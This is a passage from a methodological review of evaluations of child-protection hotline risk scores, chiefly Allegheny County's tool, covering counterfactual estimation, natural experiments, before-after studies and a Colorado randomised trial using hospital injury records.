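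The researchers then used more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline to predict repeat referrals within six months. They fitted an ordinary model to all the calls and a no-investigation model to the screened-out calls alone. The ordinary model looked better when tested against recorded outcomes, and the two did about equally well among screened-out calls. In the doubly robust evaluation, the no-investigation model was better at both ranking and calibration, and the ordinary model underestimated the risk.

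Nobody knows what would have happened to real families without a response, so Coston and colleagues also checked each model against what staff did later. If staff are good at judging danger, the children they remove or accept for services should have had high scores.

| | Ordinary model | No-investigation model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for removal from home | 48% | 62% |
| AUC for acceptance for services | 40% | 63% |
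| Share of removed children in the top half of scores | Just over 50% | 73% |

The ordinary model did worse than random scores at identifying the families that staff later helped. Hotline staff were investigating about half of all calls. If they had followed the ordinary model and kept investigating the same share of calls, they would have screened out nearly half of the children who were removed from their homes.

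The no-investigation model and the doubly robust result both rely on exchangeability, so an important fact missing from the records would distort both. The doubly robust result therefore isn't an independent test of the model. The comparison with staff decisions is useful because it doesn't have this weakness, but it assumes that staff judged the danger correctly.

Coston and colleagues say the ordinary model failed because services reduced families' risk, so it learned to score those families as low risk. That may be right, but referrals could also fall because visiting caseworkers deal with new concerns themselves. Repeat referrals are an imperfect sign of danger in screened-out families too, because a teacher who sees no response to a first call may call again.

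Injuries treated in hospital would be a better outcome for this method. The data seem to exist, because the developers' 2019 hospital analysis included about 36,000 records of children whom the county had screened out. Reweighting those records could give an estimate, for each score, of the injuries that would occur without an investigation.

The choice of evaluation also changes the conclusions about race. The no-investigation model looked poorly calibrated by race when tested against recorded outcomes. Coston and colleagues attribute this to Black families being more likely to get a response that reduced their risk. The model was well calibrated for both Black and white families in the doubly robust evaluation.

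Trying to make a model fair on recorded outcomes can therefore make it less fair. In the simulation, the model at first underrated people who would have had the bad outcome without treatment by 0.50 in both groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. After the researchers adjusted its scores to equalise the errors measured on recorded outcomes, it underrated these people by 0.58 in the group that had received more treatment and by 0.64 in the group that had received less.

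### Using information that the score leaves out

A researcher can use information that the score doesn't. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, study cases in which staff acted on information that is in the data but that the model can't use when calculating a score. The county records hotline calls, for example, but the researchers give three reasons for keeping them out of the score: case management software couldn't process speech during a call, the model had to be easy to interpret, and the county wanted to separate the immediate danger described by the caller from the longer-term risk in the family's history. The software limit has probably eased since 2021, but the other two reasons still apply. Race may also influence staff, but the county may not want it in a model.

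Leaving such a fact out biases the model. In the example, a model fitted to the uninvestigated high scorers without using severity predicts 16%. A better approach is to estimate the risk for each type of allegation first, 10% for mild and 40% for severe, and then average over all the children who have the same values for the score's inputs. This gives 25%, the right prediction when the score can't use severity. The doubly robust version replaces the first-stage estimates with adjusted outcomes, so its extra error again depends on the product of two models' errors.

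In a simulation where the model could use only 400 of 500 variables, the doubly robust version reduced the average squared error from 16.6 to 11.1. On more than 30,000 Allegheny calls, with race and the allegations left out of the score, it reduced the error from 0.290 to 0.248, and the simpler two-stage version reduced it to 0.249. But the Allegheny model predicted whether a family would be offered services if the county investigated, so the improvement is in forecasting what the agency does. The researchers also used the coded allegations, not what callers said.

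An agency that keeps its recordings could also transcribe old calls and turn the details into variables for the evaluation. This is probably the best way to make exchangeability more believable, but overlap becomes a more demanding assumption as the number of variables grows, as D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) show in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. With very many variables, overlap requires the investigated and uninvestigated groups to be nearly alike on average across them. That is unlikely at a hotline, where staff use the same information to decide which reports to investigate.

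Suppose transcripts split the example's 100 severe allegations into 75 of a kind that staff always investigate and 25 of which they investigate only five. The 20 uninvestigated children all belong to the group of 25. Their injury rate of 40% suggests that ten of those 25 would be injured without an investigation, and the mild cases add another ten injuries. There is no information about how many of the other 75 would be injured without one, so the risk for all 200 children could be anywhere from 10% to 47.5%. The earlier estimate of 25% was a single figure only because it assumed those 75 children were like the other 25.

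### How wrong could the estimate be?

Sensitivity analysis asks how much a missing fact could change the result. The limit that Rambachan and colleagues place on unseen outcomes can take the form of a ratio. If staff investigate a share p of the children with the same recorded information, and the investigated children's risk without a response is at most Γ times that of the children left alone, then:

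highest possible risk = seen risk × (1 − p + p × Γ)

In the version of the example without severity, the seen risk is 16% and p is one half. If the investigated children are at least as much at risk as the others but no more than twice as much, the risk for the whole group is between 16% and 24%. That range misses the correct answer of 25%, because the investigated children would have had an injury rate of 34% without a response, a little over twice 16%. Raising the limit to 2.5 times widens the range to between 16% and 28%, which includes the correct answer. An agency can't tell from the data which limit to use, so it has to justify its choice in some other way, perhaps by reading a sample of call notes to see how different the two groups were.

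Even a modest allowance for information missing from the records can make a score's accuracy very uncertain. Rambachan and colleagues tested a credit score on 372,346 applications to an Australian bank, about a third of which led to a loan. Assuming that nothing was missing from the records, the AUC was 64%. If applicants without loans could be up to one and a half times as likely to default as borrowers with the same file, the AUC could be anywhere from about 58% to 71%.

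Some conclusions are more secure. Mean squared error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for the rest. The researchers could rule out equal errors unless the applicants without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default. *Vector incremental treatment effects* (2026) also bounds the ratio of unseen to observed risk.

Grimon and Mills apply similar reasoning to child protection. They ask what would happen if their Colorado county let the algorithm make every screening decision. They couldn't test this directly because the law requires some investigations whatever the score. Instead, they assume that children the algorithm would screen out would have been no worse off without an investigation, and they try a range of values for how much an investigation reduces harm. The algorithm does better than the staff under these favourable assumptions, but Grimon and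 Mills say the result follows mechanically from them. If investigations had protected the children the algorithm would screen out, its advantage would be smaller or might disappear.

Comparing the accuracy of a score with that of staff decisions can be easier than measuring the accuracy of either. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, observe that cases on which the two agree don't affect the comparison. Suppose that staff investigate 400 of 1,000 children, and a rule based on the score would also pick 400, including 250 of the same children. Nobody knows what would have happened to the staff's 400 without an investigation. If we calculate a range for each method's accuracy separately and subtract one from the other, the range for the difference is 80 percentage points wide. But the staff and the rule are either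 both right or both wrong about each of the 250 children they would both investigate. The uncertainty in the difference therefore comes only from the 150 children whom staff investigated but the rule would not have, and the range shrinks to 30 points. That is still wide, but it can be enough to show which method is more accurate.

Sometimes no assumption about the missing outcomes is needed. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) give a test for whether an existing algorithm might offer the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness. If the algorithm fails, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. This works only for certain measures of accuracy and fairness, and their October 2026 draft doesn't apply it to real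 data.

Where overlap has failed, an analyst can try to extrapolate. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) bounds the missing outcomes by assuming that risk changes smoothly between similar cases. For example, if uninvestigated children who score 17 have an injury rate of 12%, and the rate changes by at most two percentage points per score band, the rate without investigation at a score of 20 is between 6% and 18%. The assumption is most likely to fail at the top of the scale, because the last band contains the most extreme families.

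Investigating high-scoring cases by default can cause both problems, because it leaves few uninvestigated children to compare and those few are unusual. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) develops a method for handling the two problems together. The method can also estimate how strong unrecorded influences would have to be in different parts of the sample to explain away a result. This would suit a hotline, where the missing details may matter a great deal for a few families and very little for the rest.

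A randomised trial can help check these assumptions. If its results differ from an estimate based on case records, the difference gives a minimum for how much the unrecorded influences matter. But *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) proves that, without further assumptions, experimental data can't give a useful maximum. So even if a trial agreed with the reweighted records, an agency couldn't conclude from that alone that its files contained everything important.

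## What can be learned from differences in staff, cut-offs and access to the score?

Estimates from case records are right only if the files contain everything that made staff worry about a child. Researchers can avoid that assumption if something unrelated to the child's danger changes the chance of an investigation, such as which screener happens to take the call, which side of a cut-off the score falls on, or whether the software displays the score that day. They can use differences between staff to estimate the risk children would face without a response, and so how well a score ranks children by that risk. Comparisons based on cut-offs or changes in access mostly measure what happens when an agency acts on a score.

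### Staff who investigate more and staff who investigate less

Suppose that chance decides which screener receives each referral, so every screener sees children in the same danger on average. One group of screeners investigates 40% of its high scorers, and 12% of all its high scorers are later injured. Another group investigates 80%, and 8% are injured. The extra investigations must explain the difference, because the two groups of children were alike. For every 100 high scorers, 40 more investigations prevent four injuries, so each extra investigation lowers a child's chance of injury by ten percentage points on average. If the first group's 40 investigations have the same average effect, 16% of high scorers would be injured under a screener who investigated nobody.

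Repeating the calculation for low scorers gives a test of the score.

| | Staff who investigate less | Staff who investigate more | A screener who investigates nobody (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers investigated | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| High scorers injured | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| Low scorers investigated | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| Low scorers injured | 4.8% | 4.2% | 5% |

Without investigations, high scorers would be 3.2 times as likely as low scorers to get hurt. The recorded rates give a ratio of 2.5 for the first group of staff and 1.9 for the second. The extrapolation also removes any hospital visits that investigations add to the records, since a screener who investigates nobody adds none. The ten-point effect, however, is a net figure. If investigations also led to more recorded injuries, the real protection would be larger than ten points.

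These results depend on screeners being assigned by chance and on the choice of screener affecting the child only through the decision to investigate. The second condition is doubtful in the western US county studied in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026). Screening teams there also choose between a formal investigation and a lighter assessment, and decide whether a caseworker must visit within three days or five. If the teams that investigate more families also choose the formal track more often, the comparison mixes the effects of the two decisions.

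Comparing staff requires that those who investigate more would also investigate every family that the others would. Suppose one screener worries most about drugs and another about truancy. The second might investigate more families overall but skip some that the first would have investigated. The difference in injuries would then depend on which families each chose as well as how many.

The last step, from 40% to zero, assumes that the first 40 investigations do as much good on average as the next 40. Staff probably start with the most alarming cases. The rate without any investigations would be 20% if an investigation lowers those children's risk by 20 percentage points instead of ten, and 12% if it doesn't lower their risk at all. Chance adds about as much uncertainty. With 1,000 high scorers in each group, the 95% interval around the 16% estimate runs from about 12% to 20%.

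The extrapolation would be shorter and more reliable if a screener investigated very few high scorers. Such screeners are rare once an agency investigates high scorers by default, so this design works best on records from before a tool's launch.

### Potential for maltreatment at home

Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) used this approach to study racial disparities in Michigan, in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*. They wanted to compare Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment, meaning whether the child would be maltreated again if left at home. This can't be observed for children who were removed, but some investigators remove children more often than others, so the researchers used those differences to extrapolate to an investigator who removes nobody. They counted a new investigation within six months as a sign of maltreatment. Calls about Black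 children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential, and hotline screeners accounted for up to 19% of that gap.

Extrapolating to a rate of zero is easier for removals than for investigations, because removals are rarer. In Allegheny County, about 9% of investigated neglect-type referrals led to a removal within three months. But the result is the risk to a child who stays at home and whose family may still be investigated or receive services. A hotline screener needs to know the risk without investigation or services.

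Allegheny County's screeners do not appear to receive referrals at random, according to the working paper *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024). The researchers therefore calculated a range for the racial gap in investigations instead of extrapolating. For one end of the range, they assumed that every child removed after an investigation would have suffered further maltreatment at home, and for the other, that none would have. Before the county introduced its risk-scoring tool, screeners were roughly 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral about a Black child than one about a white child with the same potential for further maltreatment at home. Afterwards, the gap was 6 to 7 points.

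The range is probably too narrow, because the researchers treat a child as having no potential for maltreatment if the county investigated but did not remove the child within six months. If an investigator kept a family together by finding treatment for the mother's addiction, they count her child as never having been in danger. Their method allows for uncertainty about the children whom the county removed, but not about those whom it helped at home.

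### Just above and just below a cut-off

Allegheny's high-risk default begins at a score of 18. A child whose predicted risk is just high enough for an 18 is almost the same as one who just misses it, but is much more likely to be investigated. A regression discontinuity design compares the two.

Suppose staff investigate 50% of children just below the cut-off, of whom 10% are later injured, and 75% of those just above it, of whom 8.5% are later injured. The default then prevents 1.5 injuries per 100 children near the cut-off. Because it leads to 25 more investigations per 100 children, each extra investigation lowers the risk of injury by six percentage points on average. This estimate applies only to children whom staff investigate because of the default.

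The result does not show whether the score ranks children correctly, because the children in the comparison have almost the same score. If the county replaced the score with a random number from 1 to 20 and kept the rule, the researcher could measure the effect of the default just as well, because the cut-off would assign it at random. The agency's extra investigations may even cause a dip in injuries at a score of 18, which someone plotting injuries against live scores could mistake for a failure of the model.

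With the same assumptions as for staff, a researcher could extrapolate from the two investigation rates to a rate of zero. In the example, this gives a 13% risk without an investigation, but only for children near a score of 18. To assess how well the score ranks children, the researcher would need a similar estimate elsewhere on the scale. Allegheny's low-risk rule provides a second cut-off, but it isn't much help. It applies only to families without young children, and staff can override it without a supervisor's approval, so it may change fewer decisions.

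Supervisors can override the high-risk default, and they override defaults "regularly", according to the county's own research summary, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). These overrides make the jump in investigations smaller and the estimates less precise, but they don't invalidate the comparison. The display also changes at the cut-off, from the number 17 to a high-risk message without a number, so the design measures the combined effect of the message and the default.

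A real example is the 2025 study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which found fewer injuries just above a default threshold. The study almost certainly concerns Allegheny County, because a later article by Rittenhouse describes the same project as a study of the high-risk protocol. The effects were similar across sexes, races and ages. Investigations also made it more likely that a parent went to jail, but the researchers think the investigation itself, rather than the jailing or a removal from home, improved the children's health. Recorded injuries fell even though these children had more preventive care, so raw injury rates probably understate the risk to children just above the threshold.

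A cut-off can affect staff decisions even when no rule is attached to it. In Haim and Vaithianathan's county, the software gave each score one of five risk labels and a colour from green to red, without recommending a decision. At most of the four boundaries, crossing into a higher band made no difference to what staff did. Crossing from orange to red led to more investigations, while crossing from "very low" to "low" unexpectedly led to fewer. With several boundaries and two outcomes, one or two such differences could easily arise by chance. Researchers could check this by looking for the same differences among referrals whose colour nobody saw.

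### Scores in the morning but not in the afternoon

The same county had a large group of such referrals. When it introduced its model on 16 December 2021, screening teams could see scores in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones because of a limitation in the case management system. Teams of up to four people discussed up to four referrals in an hour and did not have to follow the score. The model predicted removal within two years from 460 variables, mostly about the family's history, and did not use the current allegation.

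If chance decided which referrals came up in the morning, the difference between the two sessions would measure the effect of making the score available, not its accuracy. A researcher could test accuracy on the afternoon referrals, which came from the same county and the same months but were handled by teams that never saw the score. Seeing the score couldn't have influenced those teams, although staff would still have responded to what they read in the files.

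The abstract describes about 130,000 records, each pairing a child with a referral, and a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the gap between mornings and afternoons before the launch from the gap after it. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, a gap of 11 percentage points. If mornings had already been 10 points higher before the launch, the score added one point to the gap, but if they had been 15 points higher, it reduced the gap by four.

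Nobody knows which is closer to the truth because, according to the paper's limitations section, unreliable timestamps made the design impossible. The researchers could not tell morning from afternoon sessions throughout the period before and after the launch. The results tables use between 6,845 and 40,213 records, and many of the tables compare cases in which the team used the score with cases in which it didn't. This comparison is much weaker because teams chose whether to use the score. The results also change direction between tables.

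| Outcome | Records | Score not used | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened in (table of outcomes) | 12,243 | 39% | 46% |
| Screened in (regression without controls) | 6,845 | 52% | 45% |
| Referred again within 720 days (table of outcomes) | 12,243 | 51% | 56% |
| Referred again within 720 days (regression) | 40,213 | 49% | 45% |

The screen-in rate among users of the score is nearly the same in both comparisons, so the reversal comes from the comparison group. In the table of outcomes, that group includes the afternoon referrals, which have a low screen-in rate. The regression presumably uses a different mix of referrals.

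The lower repeat referral rate in the last row may reflect a shorter follow-up. The referral data end on 1 September 2023, less than 720 days after the launch. Unless the researchers had later records of repeat calls, no referral made with the score available had a full 720 days of follow-up, while many earlier ones did. That would also explain why the rate of repeat referrals within 75 days barely differed. Haim and Vaithianathan's data don't establish their claim that using the tool "has lead to decreased re-referrals".

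Removals within 75 days nearly tripled when teams used the score, from 0.13% to 0.36%, but these rates are based on roughly ten children in one group and 16 in the other. Removals within 720 days were 1.7% and 2.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

On validity, the researchers report that repeat referrals and removals both increased with the score. They also report that staff decisions did not predict removal over two years, and that a policy based on the score would have done better. But staff decisions could look just as poor if teams investigated the right families, and services then kept the children at home. The section has no injury data of its own and relies on the Colorado trial for the link to hospital records.

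Most consistently, teams screened in fewer low-risk referrals. In the fullest models, the drop was about four percentage points when the score was available and nine when teams used it. The effects faded over time, even as teams used the score more. Because Vaithianathan also helped build Allegheny's tool, an independent replication with reliable timestamps would be useful.

### When the software displayed the wrong score

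Staff who investigate a child with a score of 18 may be reacting to the number or to the family history behind it. For a while, a software fault in Allegheny County displayed wrong scores for some referrals, so the number no longer matched the history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied the results in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

Suppose a child should have scored 10 but the screen displayed 18. If the error was random, comparing that child with others correctly displayed as 10 gives the effect of the displayed number on staff. Comparing the child with others correctly displayed as 18 shows whether staff noticed something that the number didn't reflect.

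De-Arteaga and her co-authors found that decisions followed the scores more closely after the tool's launch, but screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Screeners must have been using other information about the children's risk, presumably from the call and the family's file. This is reassuring about staff, but it makes it harder to test scores that are in use. Two children with the same displayed score can get different responses because one is in more danger, so researchers can't assume that responses were random among children with equal scores.

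The fault could also be used to test the model by checking whether later injuries tracked the correct score or the displayed one. However, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), the published version of the working paper, reports that the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals and that the displayed score was usually close to the correct one. Serious injuries are probably too rare for such a test to work. Errors in the underlying data may also be more common for some kinds of family than for others.

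### Before and after Allegheny adopted its tool

Allegheny County decided against a randomised trial "primarily for practical reasons", according to its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Evaluators have therefore compared referrals from before and after the tool's launch. These comparisons estimate the combined effect of the score, its default rules, and anything else that changed at the same time.

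*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. It left out the first four months after the launch, when the county produced scores only if it already had a record of one of the children. One of its methods, an interrupted time series, fits one line to the monthly rates before the launch and another to those after it, then checks for a jump or a change of slope.

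They found that investigations became more accurate, though some of the gain faded, and that decisions to screen out may have become slightly less accurate. They also found that the tool and the policies around it halted a fall in the share of children investigated. This last finding assumes the fall would otherwise have continued, but it might have levelled off anyway.

Their definition of accuracy is hard to accept as a measure of danger. An investigation counts as accurate if the county takes further action, or if it takes none and someone reports the child again within 60 days. If an investigator persuades a violent father to move out and closes the case, and nobody reports the child again, the investigation counts as a mistake. If the investigator closes the case too early and a teacher reports the child a month later, the investigation counts as accurate.

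The county made other changes around the time it introduced the tool. It had required a home visit before screening out any family with a child under seven, and it lowered the age to under four. It began to require visits for home-schooled children and for families with four uninvestigated referrals in two years. Call screeners also took a larger role in recommending decisions. The small loss of accuracy among screened-out children was concentrated at ages four to six, the group that lost its automatic visit, so the visit policy is a more likely cause than the score.

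The second evaluation, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), has a longer follow-up, of 180 days after a referral. It compares neglect-type referrals, for which staff used the score, with abuse-type referrals, which the county must investigate whatever the score. After investigations of neglect-type referrals, removals were 2.7 percentage points lower than before the tool. They were also 1.5 points lower for abuse-type referrals, so a decline more than half as large occurred where the score played no part in the decision to investigate. The tool might explain the remaining 1.2 points, if the two types of referral would otherwise have changed in the same way.

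Repeat referrals also fell, by 1.2 points after an investigation and 1.4 after a screen-out. The pandemic may have contributed, but it is probably not the whole explanation. It covered most of the later period and closed schools, which normally make about 13% of the county's neglect-type referrals. But school closures should also have reduced repeat calls about abuse-type cases, and those didn't fall significantly.

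A repeat referral became more likely to be investigated if the county had investigated the first one, and less likely if it had screened the first one out. The evaluators also take this as a sign of accuracy. But the tool could produce this pattern even if its scores were worthless, because both decisions would depend on nearly the same score. A family's score is based largely on its history, so a family with a high score in March will probably have one in June, and the default will be to investigate both times.

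Rittenhouse and colleagues used 79,725 neglect-type referrals made from 2010 to September 2019, before the pandemic. They applied version 3 of the model to all those made since January 2013, so they could compare referrals with the same score before and after the launch. Once the tool was in use, screeners investigated about the same share of referrals overall as before, but more of those that scored 18 to 20. Among these high-scoring referrals, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white families shrank by six percentage points, or about 65%.

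This is convincing evidence that the tool and its default changed whom the county investigated, because the effect was largest where the default applies, and any other explanation would have to account for that. The comparison is imperfect because staff mostly saw scores from the first two versions, so a referral that version 3 scores as 18 may have appeared on screen as a 16.

The researchers go further and conclude that the tool improved children's welfare. They define a false negative as a referral that the county screens out but from which a child enters foster care within six months. The false negative rate fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of referrals about white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those about Black children. They describe the improvement as larger for white children (22% compared with 11%), but in both groups it comes to about three fewer cases per 1,000 referrals. They define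 a false positive as a referral that the county investigates but from which no child enters foster care within six months. False positives also fell, by 4% in both groups, but rose among the highest-risk referrals.

Since the share of referrals investigated hardly changed, the tool seems to have moved investigations towards families who later lost a child to foster care. This does not show that children became safer. An investigation can itself lead to a removal, so that a case that would have been a false positive counts as a success. It can also make a removal unnecessary, and the case then counts as a false positive even though the county helped the family. The researchers acknowledge this second problem, and note that false positives also fell, by 18%, when they defined them as investigations without a confirmed allegation. However, that measure depends on investigators' own decisions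 about what to confirm.

The evaluations also disagree on two matters of fact. Rittenhouse and colleagues say that, as far as they know, no other changes to screening or investigation coincided with the launch, although the 2019 evaluation lists several. They also found that racial gaps varied less between screeners after the launch, based on 29 screeners with at least 20 referrals in each period. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince had found no significant change in consistency among 11 screeners with at least 350 referrals in each period. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince thought their sample was probably too small to detect a change, but the later study's sample is more likely to contain chance differences because it includes screeners with as few as 20 referrals. Two of the later study's three authors built the tool, as they disclose.

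None of these evaluations uses hospital records. With such records, the launch could provide another estimate of the risk children would face without a response. Among referrals in the top risk group, the share investigated rose from 51% to 82%, a large enough change to extrapolate from, as in the example with two groups of staff. But the extrapolation would assume that nothing else affecting injuries changed for several years, which is hard to believe given how much changed in the county.

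### Comparing counties

Studying many counties makes it less likely that one county's other reforms explain the result. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, used aggregate data from 121 counties, where agencies applied the models after the decision to investigate. After agencies adopted the models, confirmed maltreatment didn't change significantly among white children, but it rose significantly among high-risk children, many of them from families on public assistance. Haim and Vaithianathan summarise the study as finding smaller gaps between racial groups but no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments.

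The rise in confirmed maltreatment among high-risk children isn't evidence for or against the models' accuracy. Workers who receive an alert about a family may look harder and confirm more of the maltreatment that was already there. They may also find it easier to confirm an allegation when a model has rated the family high-risk. Or maltreatment may really have increased. Counties also choose when to adopt a model, and a county that adopts one after a child's death may already be confirming more allegations because its staff are more cautious. Hospital records would help separate a real increase from a change in what workers confirm, but only partly, because caseworkers can also send children to doctors.

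### Did deaths and near-deaths fall by 23%?

None of the three evaluations of Allegheny's tool is the source of the claim that deaths and near-deaths of children fell by 23% after the county introduced it. The 2019 evaluation doesn't include deaths among its outcomes. The 2023 evaluation covers repeat referrals, services and removals, and Rittenhouse and colleagues say that they don't address welfare outside the child protection system. Without an original study, readers can't check which years the figure compares, which children it includes or what counts as a near-death.

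Chance alone could produce a fall of that size. In almost five years, only 21 children died or nearly died more than 50 days after a referral, according to the developers' 2017 report. A 23% fall from 21 is about five children, and two equally dangerous periods would often differ by that much. If the periods were equally long and the cases independent, a 23% fall would be statistically significant only if the earlier period had at least about 130 deaths and near-deaths.

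A count for the whole county would also include many children whom the tool could not have helped, such as those who die without ever having been reported and those named in abuse allegations, which the county has to investigate whatever the score. Even if a decline were well documented, the tool's effect would have to be separated from the effects of the new home-visit rules, changes in drug use and treatment, and changes in how doctors and officials classify near-deaths. For now, the 23% figure should not be treated as evidence that the tool saves lives, and even a proven effect on deaths would not show how well the score ranks children.

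## What have randomised trials of showing the score to staff found?

If families are randomly assigned to have their scores shown to staff or hidden, the two groups are alike on average, so a new home-visit rule or a change in drug use can't explain a later difference between them. Researchers have run at least three such trials, two in Colorado and one in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. In the Colorado trial that used hospital records, Grimon and Mills found fewer admissions for injury among children whose scores staff could see, even though staff did not investigate more of the high scorers in that group.

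### A county that hid some of its scores

Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties. When a household first appeared, the software randomly assigned it to a display arm, where the screening team could see the scores, or a control arm, where the software calculated the scores but hid them. Households in these files often split up and recombine, so the assignment followed the mother, and children kept it if someone reported them again. Teams in both arms opened the tool and recorded either the score or a note that there was none.

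The analysis covers 4,681 children, 2,098 of them in the control arm. The teams' notes record the score for 73% of the children in the display arm. Grimon and Mills count every child in that arm, whether or not the team looked at the score, which keeps the arms comparable. In Haim and Vaithianathan's county, teams chose whether to use the score, so the teams that used it may have had different cases from the teams that didn't.

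Hospital visits are rarely coded as maltreatment, so Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of visit into a "harm index". They put the six counts on a common scale, averaged them, and rescaled the average so that the control arm had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A rare kind of visit, such as one for assault, therefore carries as much weight in the index as a common kind.

As planned before the trial began, the researchers excluded hospital visits in the first 30 days, in case investigators had arranged them for old injuries. Investigators found injuries on 6% of the children they visited in the control arm and about 11% in the display arm, so they probably sent more display-arm children for treatment early on. But this also excludes new injuries from the first month, when some children may be in the most danger.

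The table shows the results per child. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if showing the score had no effect.

| Hospital outcome | Control arm | Difference in the display arm | Relative change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index (standard deviations) | 0 | −0.050 | n/a | 0.046 |
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −0.069 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury admissions | 0.166 | −0.034 | −21% | 0.068 |
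| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −0.016 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits involving drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −0.034 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits with a maltreatment code | 0.012 | −0.002 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Visits for assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −0.005 | −34% | 0.142 |

All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes is significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% interval for injuries runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. The six kinds of visit also overlap. For example, an urgent visit for a broken arm counts as both a high-priority admission and an injury. Children whom the agency removed during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children, so the fall of 0.05 is about a ninth of that gap.

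### How firm is the result?

The result for the harm index is only just significant at the 5% level, so small choices in the analysis can change whether it is significant. The researchers had registered the six kinds of visit in advance but not a way of combining them. Most of the other combinations they tried give similar results, but the simplest, a count of all visits for any of the six reasons, fell by 13% with a p-value of 0.100. Changing the 30-day exclusion hardly affects the size of the estimate, but including the first month raises the p-value to 0.055 and excluding two months lowers it to 0.027.

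Children in the display arm were 60% less likely to be in the top 1% of the harm index (p = 0.004), which amounts to about 20 fewer children with very frequent or serious hospital visits. Grimon and Mills hadn't registered this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests.

The estimated fall in injuries has also shrunk across versions of the paper. It was 32% in a 2024 abstract for the American Economic Association conference session *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services*, 29% in a later draft and 21% in the February 2026 version. The 2024 abstract also reported that teams with the score investigated fewer high-scoring children and more low-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills now call this pattern a statistical anomaly that came from including 544 children whose referrals went to overflow meetings, where teams never opened the tool. Leaving those children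 out is reasonable, but it changes the account of what staff did.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a modest change in injuries. Based on its margin of error, it had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if showing the score prevents about a third of injuries. Grimon and Mills put the power for injuries at 73%, but they calculated this from the effect they observed and used a 10% significance threshold. If the true fall is smaller than the one they observed, the power was lower. A small trial also tends to exaggerate the effects it detects. If the true fall were 10%, for example, the estimate could have reached significance only if chance had made it more than twice as large.

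There were mistakes in the randomisation too. The tool's developers at Auckland University of Technology, who ran the software, accidentally overwrote the assignments of 238 children, and the analysis excludes them. Correcting the error moved another 80 children from the control arm to the display arm when families recombined. The correction also made large groups of siblings with no listed mother more likely to end up in the display arm, which the analysis adjusts for. As an extreme test, Grimon and Mills assumed that the 80 children had no relevant hospital visits. The fall in the index then shrinks to 0.041, with a p-value of 0.101. None of these mistakes seems likely to have produced the whole effect, but the result is fragile.

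### Placebos, repeat referrals and removals

If families in the display arm had become less willing to go to hospital, injury visits would have fallen even if children were no safer. The best evidence against this is that about 41% of children in each arm had at least one hospital visit of any kind, with a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. Low-priority visits, which have less to do with maltreatment, were 4% higher in the display arm, but the estimate is very imprecise, and the true difference could be anywhere from a 28% fall to a 36% rise.

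Grimon and Mills had also registered cancer as a placebo outcome, as the Pittsburgh hospital study had done. Cancer visits were so rare, at about three per 1,000 children, that the test could hardly have detected anything. The rate was 44% higher in the display arm, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

For 11% of the children in the display arm, teams tried to look up the score but couldn't see it because of a fault in the tool. Those children did about as well as children in the control arm, as one would expect if the benefit came from seeing the score. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.06 to +0.10 standard deviations, so it includes both no effect and the full effect of −0.05.

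The agency's own records show no clear benefit. In the control arm, 61% of children were reported again. The rate in the display arm was 1.8 percentage points lower, with an interval from about six points lower to two points higher. The removal rate was 3.5% in the control arm and 0.3 points higher in the display arm. The true effect on removals could be anything from a reduction of a third to an increase of a half.

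Grimon and Mills think that repeat referrals are too noisy a measure. They point out that repeat reports from the police, whose reports investigators confirm more often, fell by 12.5%, while those from schools rose by 7.6%. Neither change is statistically significant, and the difference between them may be due to chance. It is reasonable to trust hospital visits more than hotline calls as a sign of harm, but a fall in repeat referrals would have made the hospital result easier to believe. The absence of that fall is a reason to repeat the trial.

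### What the hidden scores show

Comparing the two arms estimates the effect of showing staff the score. The control arm can also test the score itself, because it provides each child's score and later hospital visits without any influence from the display. When Grimon and Mills divided the control-arm children into fifths by score, the harm index, removals and the risk ratings that investigators gave after visiting all rose steadily from the lowest fifth to the highest. The pattern was similar across ethnic groups, sexes and income levels.

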